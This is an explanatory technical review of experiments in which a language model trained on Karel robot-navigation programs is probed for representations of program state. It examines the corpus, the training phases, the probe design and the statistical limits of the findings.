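# Program semantics in language models trained on robot-navigation programs

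## The robot language and what it means for a program to have a meaning

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols, and gives every possible next token a probability. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's numerical weights to make that token slightly more probable. Researchers call this next-token prediction. To write text, the network produces one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

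Nothing in the training procedure refers to what the text is about, and researchers disagree on whether a network that learns this way can come to represent what its text means. For English the dispute is hard to settle, partly because the two sides do not share a testable definition of meaning. Programs are an easier case because computer scientists can define exactly what a program does, and a machine can work it out.

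In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT (2024) trained a language model from scratch on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example is a specification, made up of five pairs of grids, followed by one program. The first grid in each pair shows the robot's world before the program runs, and the second shows it afterwards. The text never contains the states in between, such as where the robot stood after the first instruction or which way it faced after the second. Jin and Rinard then tried to read those missing states from the network's internal workings.

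### Karel

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford in the 1970s, and its programs control a robot of the same name. Stanford's introductory programming course still used it when the MIT experiments began. Researchers in program synthesis, who build systems that write a program from a description of what it should do, also adopted Karel as a benchmark. The description is usually a set of examples. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) gave their system five pairs of input and output grids, asked for a program that turns each input into its output, and held back a sixth pair as a test.

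Their version of Karel is a small programming language with conditionals, "while" loops and loops that repeat a set number of times. The robot can sense whether the way is clear in front, to the left or to the right, and whether a marker lies on its square. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses the same grammar. Jin and Rinard removed the sensing, the loops and the conditionals, and kept the five actions.

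| Instruction | Effect | When it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| move | the robot advances one square in the direction it faces | an obstacle stands directly ahead |
| turnRight | the robot makes a quarter turn clockwise | never |
| turnLeft | the robot makes a quarter turn anticlockwise | never |
| putMarker | adds one marker to the robot's square | the square already holds ten |
| pickMarker | removes one marker from the robot's square | the square holds none |

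The grid is eight squares by eight. Each square is empty or holds an obstacle, markers or the robot, which appears as an arrow pointing the way it faces. The training text lists a grid's 64 squares row by row, one token each, so the ten grids of a specification take up 640 tokens and the program after them no more than a handful. The robot hides any markers beneath it, and the researchers ignore hidden markers when they check a program's output, so a putMarker at the very end of a program has no visible effect on the final grid.

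Because this cut-down language has no loops or conditionals, the robot carries out each instruction once, in the order written, and each instruction yields exactly one new state of the grid. Every instruction the model writes therefore has one definite robot state to compare with the model's internals. The language is still not trivial, because obstacles can block moves. The same program can leave the robot in different places on different grids, and nobody can find its position by counting moves and turns without looking at where the obstacles are.

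### Meaning as a trace

Semantics is the formal study of what programs mean. One branch, operational semantics, describes "how programs compute in stepwise fashion" and how they change the state of the machine (Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef, *Structural Operational Semantics*, 1999). The MIT experiments rely on small-step semantics, a variant that gives a rule for each single step of execution and goes back to Gordon Plotkin's *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics* (1981). Lecturers at the University of Cambridge contrast it with a "big-step" style, whose rules relate a program directly to its final result.

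In Karel a program state is the full grid at one moment, including the robot's position and facing. Write s₀ for the input grid and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for the instructions. Each instruction turns one state into the next:

sᵢ = exec(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

The function exec carries out a single instruction. The trace of the program from s₀ is the sequence of states it passes through, ending in sₙ. Jin and Rinard define the meaning of a program as the collection of its traces, one for every possible input.

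For example, a robot starts at (0,0), facing east, on an open grid where x increases to the east and y to the north. Its program is turnRight, move, turnLeft, move.

| After | Position | Facing | Obstacle ahead | Shown in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0,0) | east | no | yes, in the input grid |
| turnRight | (0,0) | south | no | no |
| move | (0,−1) | south | no | no |
| turnLeft | (0,−1) | east | no | no |
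| move | (1,−1) | east | no | yes, in the output grid |

The robot ends one square east and one square south of where it began, facing its original direction. If it starts facing north instead, the same four instructions take it through (1,0) to (1,1). A program therefore has one trace per input, and its meaning has to include all of them.

The specification shows the first and last rows, which do not determine the rows between them. The program move, turnRight, move, turnLeft also takes the robot from (0,0) facing east to (1,−1) facing east, but it goes by way of (1,0), and the two traces have no intermediate state in common. Bunel and colleagues use the term program aliasing for cases where several different programs fit the same examples. Aliasing is common in practice. When they trained a model on the fuller Karel language to reproduce reference programs, its top-ranked program worked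 on all six grid pairs in 71.9% of test cases but matched the reference program in only 39.9%.

Extra examples narrow the choice of programs. If there is an obstacle at (1,0), the first program still reaches (1,−1) because its path avoids the obstacle. The obstacle blocks the second program's first move, so that program finishes at (0,−1). A specification of five grid pairs, each with its own layout, rules out many wrong programs in this way, but it cannot guarantee that only one is left.

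Tracing is one of several possible definitions of a program's meaning. Jin and Rinard defend it partly by analogy with how people work with code. Studies of novice programmers link the ability to trace a program with the ability to explain it, and experts also trace programs, in their heads and with debugging tools. A reader could reject this analogy without affecting the experiment. The definition gives the experiment a precise target, the small steps of each program, which the training text leaves out even though it includes the big-step facts.

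### Simplifying the state

A full state has 64 squares, most of which never change while a program runs. The experimenters needed a smaller representation of the state to compare with the model's internals, so they used abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It runs a program on simplified values while ensuring that the simplified result never contradicts the true one.

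The standard illustration replaces every integer by its sign: −, 0 or +. The signs of two numbers always determine the sign of their product. For example, a negative times a positive is negative, as in −3 × 5 = −15. The signs don't always determine the sign of a sum. A negative plus a positive can be positive (−3 + 5) or negative (−5 + 3), so a correct abstract calculation has to return "unknown". Replacing numbers by their signs loses information, and whether the loss matters depends on the operation.

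The robot's abstract state keeps three features of the full grid: the direction the robot faces, its position as an offset from where it started, and whether an obstacle stands directly ahead. In the example, the robot starts at (0,0), so its offset equals its coordinates and the middle columns of the table are already the abstract trace. The abstract state omits markers, so putMarker and pickMarker change only the full state.

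Updating the three features takes different amounts of information. The old facing and the instruction determine the new facing, just as the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product. Updating the offset requires the facing and also the obstacle feature, which shows whether a move will succeed. The obstacle feature is like the sign of a sum, which the signs of the two numbers don't always determine. After a turnRight, the old abstract state doesn't determine whether the square now ahead is free. A system that tracks all three features through a program must therefore keep consulting the layout of the input grid.

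### Reading a network's activations

The language model used here is a Transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer processes in turn, until the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The activations have no labels to show what they represent. For each instruction the model writes, Jin and Rinard average the activations over the layers into one list of 1,024 numbers, called the model state.

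A probing classifier, or probe, is a tool for finding out what a language model's activations encode. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up paper, describes the usual method. The researcher runs the language model over a body of text and records its activations, along with a label for the property of interest at each point in the text. The probe, a much smaller network, then learns to predict the label from the activations while the language model stays fixed. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the researcher takes this as evidence that the language model learned to encode the property as a by-product of predicting text.

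In the example, when the model writes its second instruction, move, the probe receives only the 1,024 numbers of the model state, not the grids or the program. Its output should be that the robot faces south, stands at offset (0,−1) and has no obstacle ahead. The researchers know the correct output because they can run the program.

The weakness of this method is that researchers train the probe on the very labels they want to find, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned to work out as well as what the model contains. John Hewitt and Percy Liang found in 2019 that on certain tasks probes can do about as well with random labels as with real ones. One common remedy is to allow only very simple probes, but these can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. In the Karel experiments, the activations might hold just the input grids and the instructions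 so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself.

There is at least some reason to expect a model to track the robot. Suppose the model has written turnRight, move, turnLeft and has one instruction left to write. The output grid shows the robot at (1,−1), facing east. A model that represents the robot as now at (0,−1), also facing east, can easily predict that the last instruction is move. In the follow-up, Jin and Rinard make the general point that knowing the next-to-last state helps to predict the last instruction, so training on prediction could reward a model for inferring states it never sees. Whether it does is an empirical question.

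### The hypothesis under test

Jin and Rinard set out to reject the hypothesis that language models of code trained only to predict the next token of text "do not model the formal semantics of the underlying programming language." A single clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim this general, so a toy language is a sensible place to look for one. They conclude only that training on prediction alone does not rule out a model acquiring the semantics. How often larger models trained on ordinary code do acquire it is a separate question.

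The hypothesis comes from an argument about language in general. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish a language's form, its observable marks or sounds, from meaning, the relation between those forms and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a language model learns from form alone and so cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They extend the argument to code with the example of a model that learns from all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to execute a program, a task for which they say its training data are insufficient. They grant that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, could supply part of what is missing, but only if the learner's developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them.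 Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalised this debate. Their idealised learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and must use the answers to work out which expressions are equivalent. A finite number of queries is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, but may not be if values can change with context. They construct a family of Python-like languages, each with its own hidden number M, in which programs check whether another number is smaller than M. No finite set of queries can distinguish a very large M from an infinite one.

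The Karel training text is closer to the exception that Bender and Koller allow than to their main case. The grids before and after each program serve as unit tests, so a positive result would not bear on their claim about code without any inputs or outputs. The experiment can test their condition for the exception, which is that the learner must be specially equipped to identify inputs and outputs. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf Transformer with no such equipment built in, so if it learns the semantics anyway, the equipment was not needed. They also note that the proof by Merrill and colleagues rests on strong assumptions that their own setting does not meet. The reason is probably that Karel has no variables, so each instruction stands for the same operation on grids wherever it appears in a program. This resembles the case in which the idealised learner succeeds.

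The definitions of meaning differ as well. Philosophers distinguish the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends by it, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces to the tradition of Paul Grice. Bender and Koller accept that this distinction matters less for programming languages, and they define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Three left turns and one right turn have the same meaning under that definition but different meanings under the trace definition, because a robot that starts out facing east and turns left three times passes through north and west on its way to south. The Karel experiments thus test for more than the input-output behaviour in Bender and Koller's Java example, but in a much smaller language than Java.

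## How the model was trained and how its programs improved

### Building the corpus

To build each sample, Jin and Rinard drew a random reference program of 6 to 10 instructions and five random input grids, then ran the program on each grid to get its output. The sample starts with the specification, which lists each input grid followed by its output grid, and ends with the program. Every program in the corpus is therefore a correct answer to the specification before it.

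The corpus contains 500,000 such samples. A separate test set has 10,000 specifications generated the same way, except that their reference programs have 1 to 10 instructions. Many of these programs are therefore shorter than any in the corpus, which later lets the researchers check whether the model merely recalls states it has seen.

The sampling appears to be uniform, with every length equally likely and every instruction equally likely at every position. The test set contains 6,473 different reference programs, and uniform sampling of 10,000 programs should produce about 6,470 different ones. There are about 12.2 million possible programs of 6 to 10 instructions, so the corpus of 500,000 samples can include at most about 4% of them. Under uniform sampling, it would include nearly all of the 15,625 six-instruction programs but only about 1% of the ten-instruction ones.

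Uniform sampling also means that the program text has no patterns of its own. In ordinary code, some words tend to follow others, and a model can predict a good deal from those patterns alone. In this corpus, "move" is as likely after "turnLeft" as after "pickMarker". Except for where a program ends, a model can predict the instructions better than chance only by using the specification.

### The model and the training run

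The model is a 350-million-weight version of CodeGen, a Transformer designed for writing code. Jin and Rinard used the design but not its developers' trained weights, so their model started with no exposure to English or other programming languages. In the 2023 version of the experiment, every grid symbol and instruction was a special token whose representation the model had to learn from scratch, so the token for "move" had no prior association with the English word.

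Training ran for 76,000 batches of 32,768 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch can change the weights, rose to 0.00005 over roughly the first 3,000 batches. It then fell linearly and would have reached zero at batch 80,000. The run took about eight days on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

The model learned to predict every token of a sample, and the program makes up only about 1% of those tokens. The random input grids are mostly unpredictable. The output grids are easier, since most squares are copied from the input. The hard part is predicting where the robot ends up, and the earlier input-output pairs in a specification contain clues to that. In the 2023 version, Jin and Rinard found that the model predicted each successive output grid better than the one before. They took this as evidence of program induction, which means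 predicting what an unseen program will do from examples of its behaviour. However, the model could improve in this way by guessing the program's overall effect, without representing its individual steps.

### Conflicting accounts of the corpus

Jin and Rinard have given several inconsistent descriptions of the experiment. They first released the paper in May 2023 as *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*. The published version came out in 2024, and the conference website lists it under another title, *Emerging Representations of Formal Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

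The programs in the 2023 corpus came from an older sampler that produced at most eight instructions and about 2.5 on average, and about half of them had only one instruction. The test set had 5,000 specifications, and training ran for 64,000 batches. The final model's accuracy fell from 100% on specifications from one-instruction programs to 92.7% at seven instructions and 85.6% at eight, though only 32 test programs were that long. Because so many programs were trivial, a high average score in that version meant less than the same score in the published version, where the reference programs in the corpus have at least six instructions.

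The paper's conclusion also became narrower. The 2023 version presented the results as support for the position that "meaning is learnable from form". The published version rejects only the hypothesis about language models of code.

*Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard's follow-up paper, puts the corpus at 1 million samples, and MIT News reported more than 1 million puzzles, but the training figures favour the smaller count of 500,000. The follow-up reports the same 92.4% accuracy and 2.5 billion tokens as the published version, so it almost certainly analyses the same trained model and is not an independent replication. Both papers describe the training as about six passes over the corpus. Every sample contains 640 tokens of grids, so six passes over 1 million samples would take at least 3.8 billion tokens, more than the whole run used. Six passes over 500,000 samples would take a little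 under 2 billion, which leaves room for padding. Anyone rerunning the experiment from the public code would do well to settle the count first.

The follow-up also gives the program lengths as 6 to 10 instructions in one passage and 5 to 9 in another. The first range is probably right, because the second passage treats the states after the sixth to tenth instructions as final grids the model was given.

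### How the researchers score a program

To test the model, Jin and Rinard give it a specification and have it write a program by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They allow only program tokens, so the model cannot start generating a grid partway through. Generation stops at an end marker or after 14 tokens.

A program counts as correct if it turns each of the five input grids into its output grid. Because of aliasing, it need not match the reference program. Generative accuracy, the share of test specifications for which the model writes a correct program, reached 92.4% at the end of training. The measure checks a program only against the five pairs that the model has already seen, with no held-back sixth pair like the one Bunel and colleagues used. Some of the programs counted as correct may therefore fit those five pairs by luck and fail on a new grid.

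### Three phases

Jin and Rinard also followed two features of the text itself. One is the number of different programs that the model writes across the test set. The other is perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model has a perplexity of 5 on the five instructions if it spreads its probability evenly over them, and a perplexity of 1 if it predicts every token correctly with complete certainty.

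From these curves the authors distinguish three phases of training.

| Phase | Part of the run | Programs the model writes | Perplexity on reference programs | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | up to 50% | often highly repetitive | flat from about 20% of the run | about 10% |
| Syntax acquisition | 50% to 75% | much more varied | falls sharply | 10% to 25% |
| Semantics acquisition | 75% to the end | about as varied as before | keeps falling at the same rate | 25% to over 90% |

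About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every specification with the same program, nine pickMarkers in a row. That program doesn't move the robot and can remove only the markers hidden under it, so the visible grid never changes. The program is correct whenever the reference program also leaves all five grids looking the same, so the 10% in the first phase is not evidence that the model had learned to use the specifications.

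This happens more often than one might expect. Two of the five one-instruction programs, putMarker and pickMarker, have no visible effect. Of the 25 two-instruction programs six have none: the four pairs of marker instructions, and a left turn with a right turn in either order. In general, the share of n-instruction programs that contain no move and whose turns cancel out is

(0.8ⁿ + 2 × 0.4ⁿ) / 4

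This falls from 40% for one instruction to about 3% for ten, and averages 12% over the ten lengths. A few programs with blocked moves or round trips would add slightly to the total. The model could therefore stay at the plateau of about 10% without using the specification.

The second phase begins with a real change, but "syntax" is an odd name for it. In this version of Karel every sequence of instructions is grammatical, and the decoding rule excludes everything else, so the model has hardly any grammar left to learn. Perplexity on the reference programs falls during this phase. Because the instructions are drawn independently at random, learning when programs stop can help only a little, and most of any improvement has to come from the grids. The model is therefore already learning how instructions relate to their effects during the phase named for syntax.

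The jump in the last phase may also make the learning look more sudden than it was. A program is correct only if the whole program is right, so small gains per instruction compound. A model that got each instruction of an eight-instruction program right 84% of the time, independently, would get the whole program right about 25% of the time. At 99% per instruction, it would do so 92% of the time. This matches the rise in the last quarter of training and is consistent with the steady fall in perplexity. Aliasing complicates the real relation, since a model can recover from an unusual choice by writing a different correct program.

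The paper separates the phases by qualitative differences between the curves, and the boundaries are round numbers. The model's programs were recorded every 4,000 batches, about 5% of the run, so the data cannot place the boundaries much more precisely than that. A more serious limitation is that all the curves come from one run with one learning-rate schedule. The learning rate had already fallen to about 30% of its peak at the start of the last phase, and it fell to about 5% by the end. Models often improve as the learning rate falls, so a different schedule might shift the phases or blur them together. Several runs with different random starting weights would show how stable the pattern is, but the paper reports no such runs.

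I would trust the broad order, in which varied output comes before correct output, more than the dates or the names.

### Shorter programs and unpredictable tokens

Jin and Rinard gave the model new specifications whose reference programs had 6 to 10 instructions, as in training. As training progressed, the model's programs became shorter on average than the reference programs, even as more of them were correct.

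A correct program can be shorter because random programs contain a lot of waste. Two in five end with a marker instruction, which never shows in the final grid. Others turn left and then right. The 2023 version includes a case in which the model's program was two instructions shorter than the reference. Proving the two equivalent takes three steps:

1. Swap a putMarker with the turnLeft next to it, since their order makes no difference.
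2. Delete a turnLeft followed by a turnRight.
3. Replace turnRight, move, turnLeft, move with move, turnRight, move, turnLeft, which has the same result if no obstacle is in the way.

Jin and Rinard argued that reliably finding shorter equivalent programs takes some knowledge of semantics, because nothing in the training procedure pushes a model towards them. But the sampling does favour short programs. Any particular six-instruction program is 25 times as common in the corpus as any particular eight-instruction program, so when both fit a specification, a good predictor should rate the shorter one as more likely.

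Greedy decoding also makes the generated programs shorter, as the authors acknowledge. For example, a model could ignore the grids and learn only how long programs tend to be. After six instructions, a program has a 20% chance of ending, and each of the five possible instructions has a 16% chance of coming next. Greedy decoding would always end the program there because ending is the most likely option, although the reference programs average eight instructions. Short programs alone are therefore weak evidence of semantic knowledge. Programs that are both short and correct are better evidence, but mostly because they are correct.

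The model's perplexity on the reference programs stayed above its perplexity on its own programs by a constant margin. Jin and Rinard expected some gap, because greedy decoding picks the tokens that the model rates highest. Since the gap did not change, they conclude that the model kept underfitting the reference programs as it got more specifications right, and that its growing accuracy cannot come entirely from modelling the surface distribution of program tokens.

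A gap of this kind would remain even if the model fitted the training distribution perfectly. No specification reveals whether the reference program ended with a putMarker, a pickMarker or neither, so even the best possible predictor would be unsure of those tokens, though it could still write a correct program every time. The constant gap therefore does not show that the model has departed from the training distribution.

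In the 2023 run, by contrast, perplexity on the reference programs rose sharply, and the rise seemed to come before the gains in accuracy. The authors described this as the model moving beyond imitation. In the published run, perplexity fell throughout the second half of training. The two runs used different corpora, so their results don't contradict each other, but a model can evidently learn to write correct programs without a rise in perplexity.

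The design of the corpus is a better argument against copying than either finding. The program text has so few patterns that a model reproducing only those would score about as badly as the nine pickMarkers. To reach 92.4%, the model must use the relation between grids and instructions. That relation is also a statistical regularity in the training text, so the model may have learned only correlations, but the result shows that these include how programs change grids.

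### Straight-line programs on a small grid

Straight-line programs, which have no loops or conditionals, lack much of what makes code hard to understand. In the full language, a "while" loop can run twice on one grid and six times on another, and a conditional can send the robot down different paths. In the cut-down language, the grid can affect the robot's path only by blocking a move. Each program in the corpus updates the state at most ten times, on a grid where the robot can never be more than seven squares from its starting row or column.

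In a world this small, a model might find correct programs without tracking the robot's position after every instruction. The specification shows where the robot starts and finishes. If it ends up two squares ahead and one to the right, a model could learn which instructions usually produce that displacement and use the five examples to choose among them. Obstacles make this harder, but still possible. A model that did track the robot's position could write the same program and earn the same score, so generative accuracy can't be used to determine which method a model uses.

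## Reading the robot's current state from the model's activations

Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations to find out whether it tracks the robot while it writes. At the end of training, the best probe scored 82.3 out of 100 on the robot's current state. Interpreting this score depends on when they recorded the activations, how they compressed them, how large a probe they allowed and how well a probe could do by guessing.

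### The trace dataset

The procedure starts with a specification. The model writes a program for it by greedy decoding, one instruction at a time, while an ordinary interpreter outside the network runs each instruction on the input grids. Three equations describe step i:

- model stateᵢ = LM(inputs, outputs, model states 1 to i−1)
- tokenᵢ = the token that the network rates most probable, given model stateᵢ
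- program stateᵢ = exec(tokenᵢ, program stateᵢ₋₁)

LM stands for the network, and program state₀ is the input grid. In the first equation, the network processes the specification and the program so far. The notation omits the earlier instructions, but the network receives each one as input at the step after it. The last equation is the single-step rule from the definition of a trace. The interpreter applies it to all five input grids, so each model state corresponds to five program states. The network never receives the interpreter's results.

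A trace dataset is a list of these pairs. For each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, Jin and Rinard build one trace dataset from training specifications and another from test specifications. They train the probes on the first 100,000 traces of the training dataset and score them on the test dataset.

Each checkpoint gets new probes, since an old probe can fail simply because the activations have changed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe trained on the starting version of a model lost more accuracy during further training than probes refitted at each step.

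The program states come from the program the model wrote, and the 2023 version of the experiment kept the traces of programs that fail their specifications. The probe therefore has to predict where the robot would be under the model's own instructions, even when they are wrong. A probe could in principle read the robot's state from the activations of a model that writes bad programs.

### The instruction that the model has yet to read

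In the equations, the network produces the model state first and then generates the next instruction from it. Jin and Rinard record the activations before the network has received that instruction as input, but the program state they call "current" is the one after the instruction has run.

The earlier example program shows the effect. The robot starts at (0,0), facing east, on an open grid.

| Step | Instructions the network has read | Next instruction | "Current" state | State one step back |
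|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | turnRight | (0,0), south | (0,0), east |
| 2 | turnRight | move | (0,−1), south | (0,0), south |
| 3 | turnRight, move | turnLeft | (0,−1), east | (0,−1), south |
| 4 | turnRight, move, turnLeft | move | (1,−1), east | (0,−1), east |

At step 1, the model has processed only the specification. To identify the current state, a probe must extract from the activations both the direction the robot faces in the input grid and the fact that the model is about to write turnRight. This is possible because, under greedy decoding, the model's final activations determine the next instruction. The previous state should be easier to recover because it depends only on text the model has already processed.

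In an additional experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model follow randomly generated reference programs, so it could not predict the next instruction. The largest probe scored 82.5 on the state one step back and 63.8 on the current state. Three of the five instructions leave the robot's direction unchanged, so even perfect knowledge of the old direction would predict the new one only 60% of the time. In the main experiment, the model chooses its own instructions, and its activations can contain that choice.

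The follow-up paper describes the timing differently. Jin and Rinard average the activations "after processing each program token", although they also describe this as the same strategy as before. If they paired those activations with the state that the token had just produced, the follow-up's probes had the easier task of reading the state one step earlier. Comparing scores between the two papers requires first checking the code for this offset.

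### Averaging over the layers

A CodeGen network of this size has 20 layers, and each produces 1,024 numbers per token. Averaging over the layers reduces these 20,480 numbers to 1,024, which form the model state.

The average does not treat all layers equally. In a Transformer, each layer adds its contribution to a running total and passes the total on. Write x for the token's initial representation and d₁ to d₂₀ for the contributions. Leaving aside some rescaling inside the network, the average of the 20 totals is

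x + d₁ + (19/20)·d₂ + (18/20)·d₃ + … + (1/20)·d₂₀

In the average, the first layer's contribution keeps its full weight because it is part of every total, while the last layer's contribution counts for a twentieth. A network usually determines its next token in the later layers, so the average probably dilutes the information about the coming instruction, which a probe needs to identify the current state.

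Averaging over all layers also hides where in the network the robot's state appears. Other studies of code models probe each layer separately. *CodeRL+* (2025) uses linear probes to predict the values of variables in Python programs, and *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tests whether linear probes can recover a program's result. Probe accuracy can differ a good deal between layers. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), it rose through layer 20 of one 28-layer model and then fell.

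These objections apply mainly to low scores. Averaging cannot add information, so if a probe succeeds on the averaged activations, the original activations contained the information it used. A failure might only mean that averaging removed that information.

### Three probes and one score

The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The other two probes are small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The smaller one has a single hidden layer. It computes 256 weighted sums, rescales them, replaces negative values with zero, and applies a linear probe to the result. The largest probe adds a second hidden layer of 1,024 sums. For a question with four possible answers, such as the robot's facing, the three probes have about 4,000, 264,000 and 532,000 adjustable weights. Even the largest probe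 is far smaller than the language model, which has 350 million.

The reported training lengths for the probes are hard to believe. The published paper gives 100 million steps of 1,024 examples each, or roughly a million passes over 100,000 traces. The follow-up gives 10 million steps for what should be the same settings. Both numbers would be more plausible as counts of examples, which would mean 1,000 and 100 passes respectively. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Jin and Rinard tuned the training until the probes had nearly stopped improving. In the follow-up, they also compared these settings with a recipe that used more data and smaller batches, and the general trends stayed the same, though some scores shifted slightly.

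Each probe predicts the three features of the abstract state. Jin and Rinard combine the three accuracies into their measure, semantic content, by taking the geometric mean:

semantic content = (facing × offset × obstacle)^(1/3)

For the state after a program's first instruction, the largest probe scored 89.1% on facing, 93.3% on the offset and 79.5% on the obstacle. The semantic content is the geometric mean of these three scores, 87.1.

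The ordinary average of the three accuracies would be 87.3, nearly the same as the geometric mean. The two differ more when one accuracy is much lower than the others. The linear probe's accuracies on the same state were 46.7%, 85.0% and 73.7%, which give a semantic content (the geometric mean) of 66.4 and an ordinary average of 68.5.

A semantic content of 87.1 summarizes the probe's accuracy on the three features separately, not how often it gets the whole abstract state right. If its errors on the features were independent, it would get all three right in 66% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because a probe that gets the robot's direction wrong is also likely to get what lies ahead wrong.

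### Scores at the end of training

For the robot's current state, the final semantic content, averaged over all steps of the test programs, was 63.2 with a linear probe, 79.1 with one hidden layer and 82.3 with two. The 2023 version used only a linear probe and tested only for the direction the robot was facing. Random guessing gets that direction right 25% of the time, a much lower baseline than the one for semantic content.

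Only one of the five instructions, the move, can change the robot's position, and it has no effect when an obstacle blocks the way. If the model's first instructions were spread evenly over the five, a probe that always answered "no change of position" would therefore be right at least 80% of the time. If the square ahead were also blocked a quarter of the time, that probe would be right 85% of the time, and one that always answered "no obstacle" would score 75% on the obstacle feature.

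The table compares the scores after the first instruction with two kinds of guess under these assumptions. The blind guess uses no information from the activations. The guess from the input grid is based on perfect knowledge of the robot's starting grid, without knowledge of the coming instruction.

| Feature | Blind guess | Guess from the input grid | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
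|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing | 25 | 60 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 89.1 |
| Offset | 85 | 85 | 85.0 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Obstacle ahead | 75 | about 81 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Semantic content | about 54 | about 75 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 87.1 |

On the offset and the obstacle, the linear probe looks no better than a blind guess. On the facing, it does better than a blind guess but worse than a guess based on a perfect reading of the input grid. The larger probes clearly beat both guesses on the facing, and they could hardly do so unless the activations reflected the instruction the model was about to write. The obstacle scores are the least impressive, since even the largest probe's 79.5% is slightly below what someone could score from the input grid without knowing the instruction.

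These estimates are rough because they depend on how often obstacles block the robot and on which instructions the model prefers. The model's programs are shorter than the reference programs, so it may use fewer instructions on markers and more on moves, which would lower the estimate for the offset. Guessing also becomes less accurate later in a program. After five random instructions, the chance that none was a move is only 33%, although blocked moves and return trips raise the share of robots on their starting square. The average of 82.3 over all steps is therefore further above guessing than it would be if every state came after a single instruction.

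### How the score moves during training

Jin and Rinard repeated the measurement throughout training. Semantic content was noisy in the first phase, reached its lowest point in the middle phase and then rose until the end of training.

The early scores reflect the generated programs more than the model. While the model answered every specification with nine pickMarkers, the robot never moved, so the offset was always zero and the facing and obstacle features kept their values from the input grid. If a quarter of robots face an obstacle, a probe with no information would score (0.25 × 1 × 0.75)^(1/3), or about 57%. If the activations preserved the input grids well, the score could be far higher. It would then drop as soon as the model switched to a repetitive program that moved the robot.

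In the middle phase, the more varied programs sent the robot to different places, so the probes could no longer benefit from lucky guesses, and the activations did not yet contain enough information about the robot to make up for this. The later rise is more interesting because the programs had stopped becoming more varied by then. The probes had the same size and training procedure at every checkpoint, so the higher scores must come from a change in the activations or in the programs the model wrote.

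### The correlation with generative accuracy

Generative accuracy rose over the same period. For the second half of training, Jin and Rinard regressed the two measures on each other and got an R² of 0.904 with the linear probe, 0.886 with one hidden layer and 0.821 with two. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other accounts for. In the 2023 version, they reported a stronger correlation over the training run, 0.968, and concluded that the probe's score almost completely explained the variation in the model's ability to write correct programs.

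These are impressive numbers, but they rest on very few points. The p-values reveal how many. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated, and for a straight-line fit it follows from R² and the number of points n through

t² = (n − 2) × R² / (1 − R²)

One of the weaker correlations in the same set of results has an R² of 0.527 and a p-value of 0.027. These values fit a correlation over nine points, for which t² is 7 × 0.527 / 0.473 = 7.80 and t is 2.79, giving a p-value of 0.027 with seven degrees of freedom. Eight points would give 0.041 and ten would give 0.017. Checkpoints every 4,000 batches from batch 44,000 to batch 76,000 also total nine.

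The R² values are imprecise because they come from only nine checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.96 around 0.821 and from about 0.61 to 0.98 around 0.904, so the data cannot show that one probe's score tracks generative accuracy more closely than another's.

The checkpoints are also not independent, since each starts from the weights of the one before. Two quantities that both rise over time correlate strongly whatever they measure. For example, the numbers 1 to 9 have an R² of 0.95 with their squares and 0.86 with their cubes. The observed values fall in the same range, so two rising quantities could produce them even if neither influenced the other.

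The learning rate fell steadily across these nine checkpoints, which could explain both curves. R² is also the same whichever quantity goes on which axis, so it cannot show whether better tracking of the robot's state leads to better programs or the reverse. The two may also be linked mechanically, because when a program is correct, the robot's last state appears in the output grid, where the model can copy it. As more programs become correct, the model can copy the state more often, and the probe's task gets easier even if the model is no better at tracking the robot.

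In Jin and Rinard's experiment with empty output grids, the linear probe's score on the current state again rose with generative accuracy, with an R² of 0.859. When they scored the probe on false labels, computed as if turnLeft and turnRight had swapped meanings, the R² was 0.827. The similar result is expected because the false labels closely resemble the true ones, but it means that a strong correlation cannot identify which set of labels the model has learned.

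In other models, probe accuracy and output accuracy have diverged. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe still recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance. In a separate test, one model's recall fell over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while a probe's accuracy showed no trend. Both results come from much larger models that were trained differently, and the second comes from a single run, but they show that a network's activations can contain a state that its output doesn't reflect.

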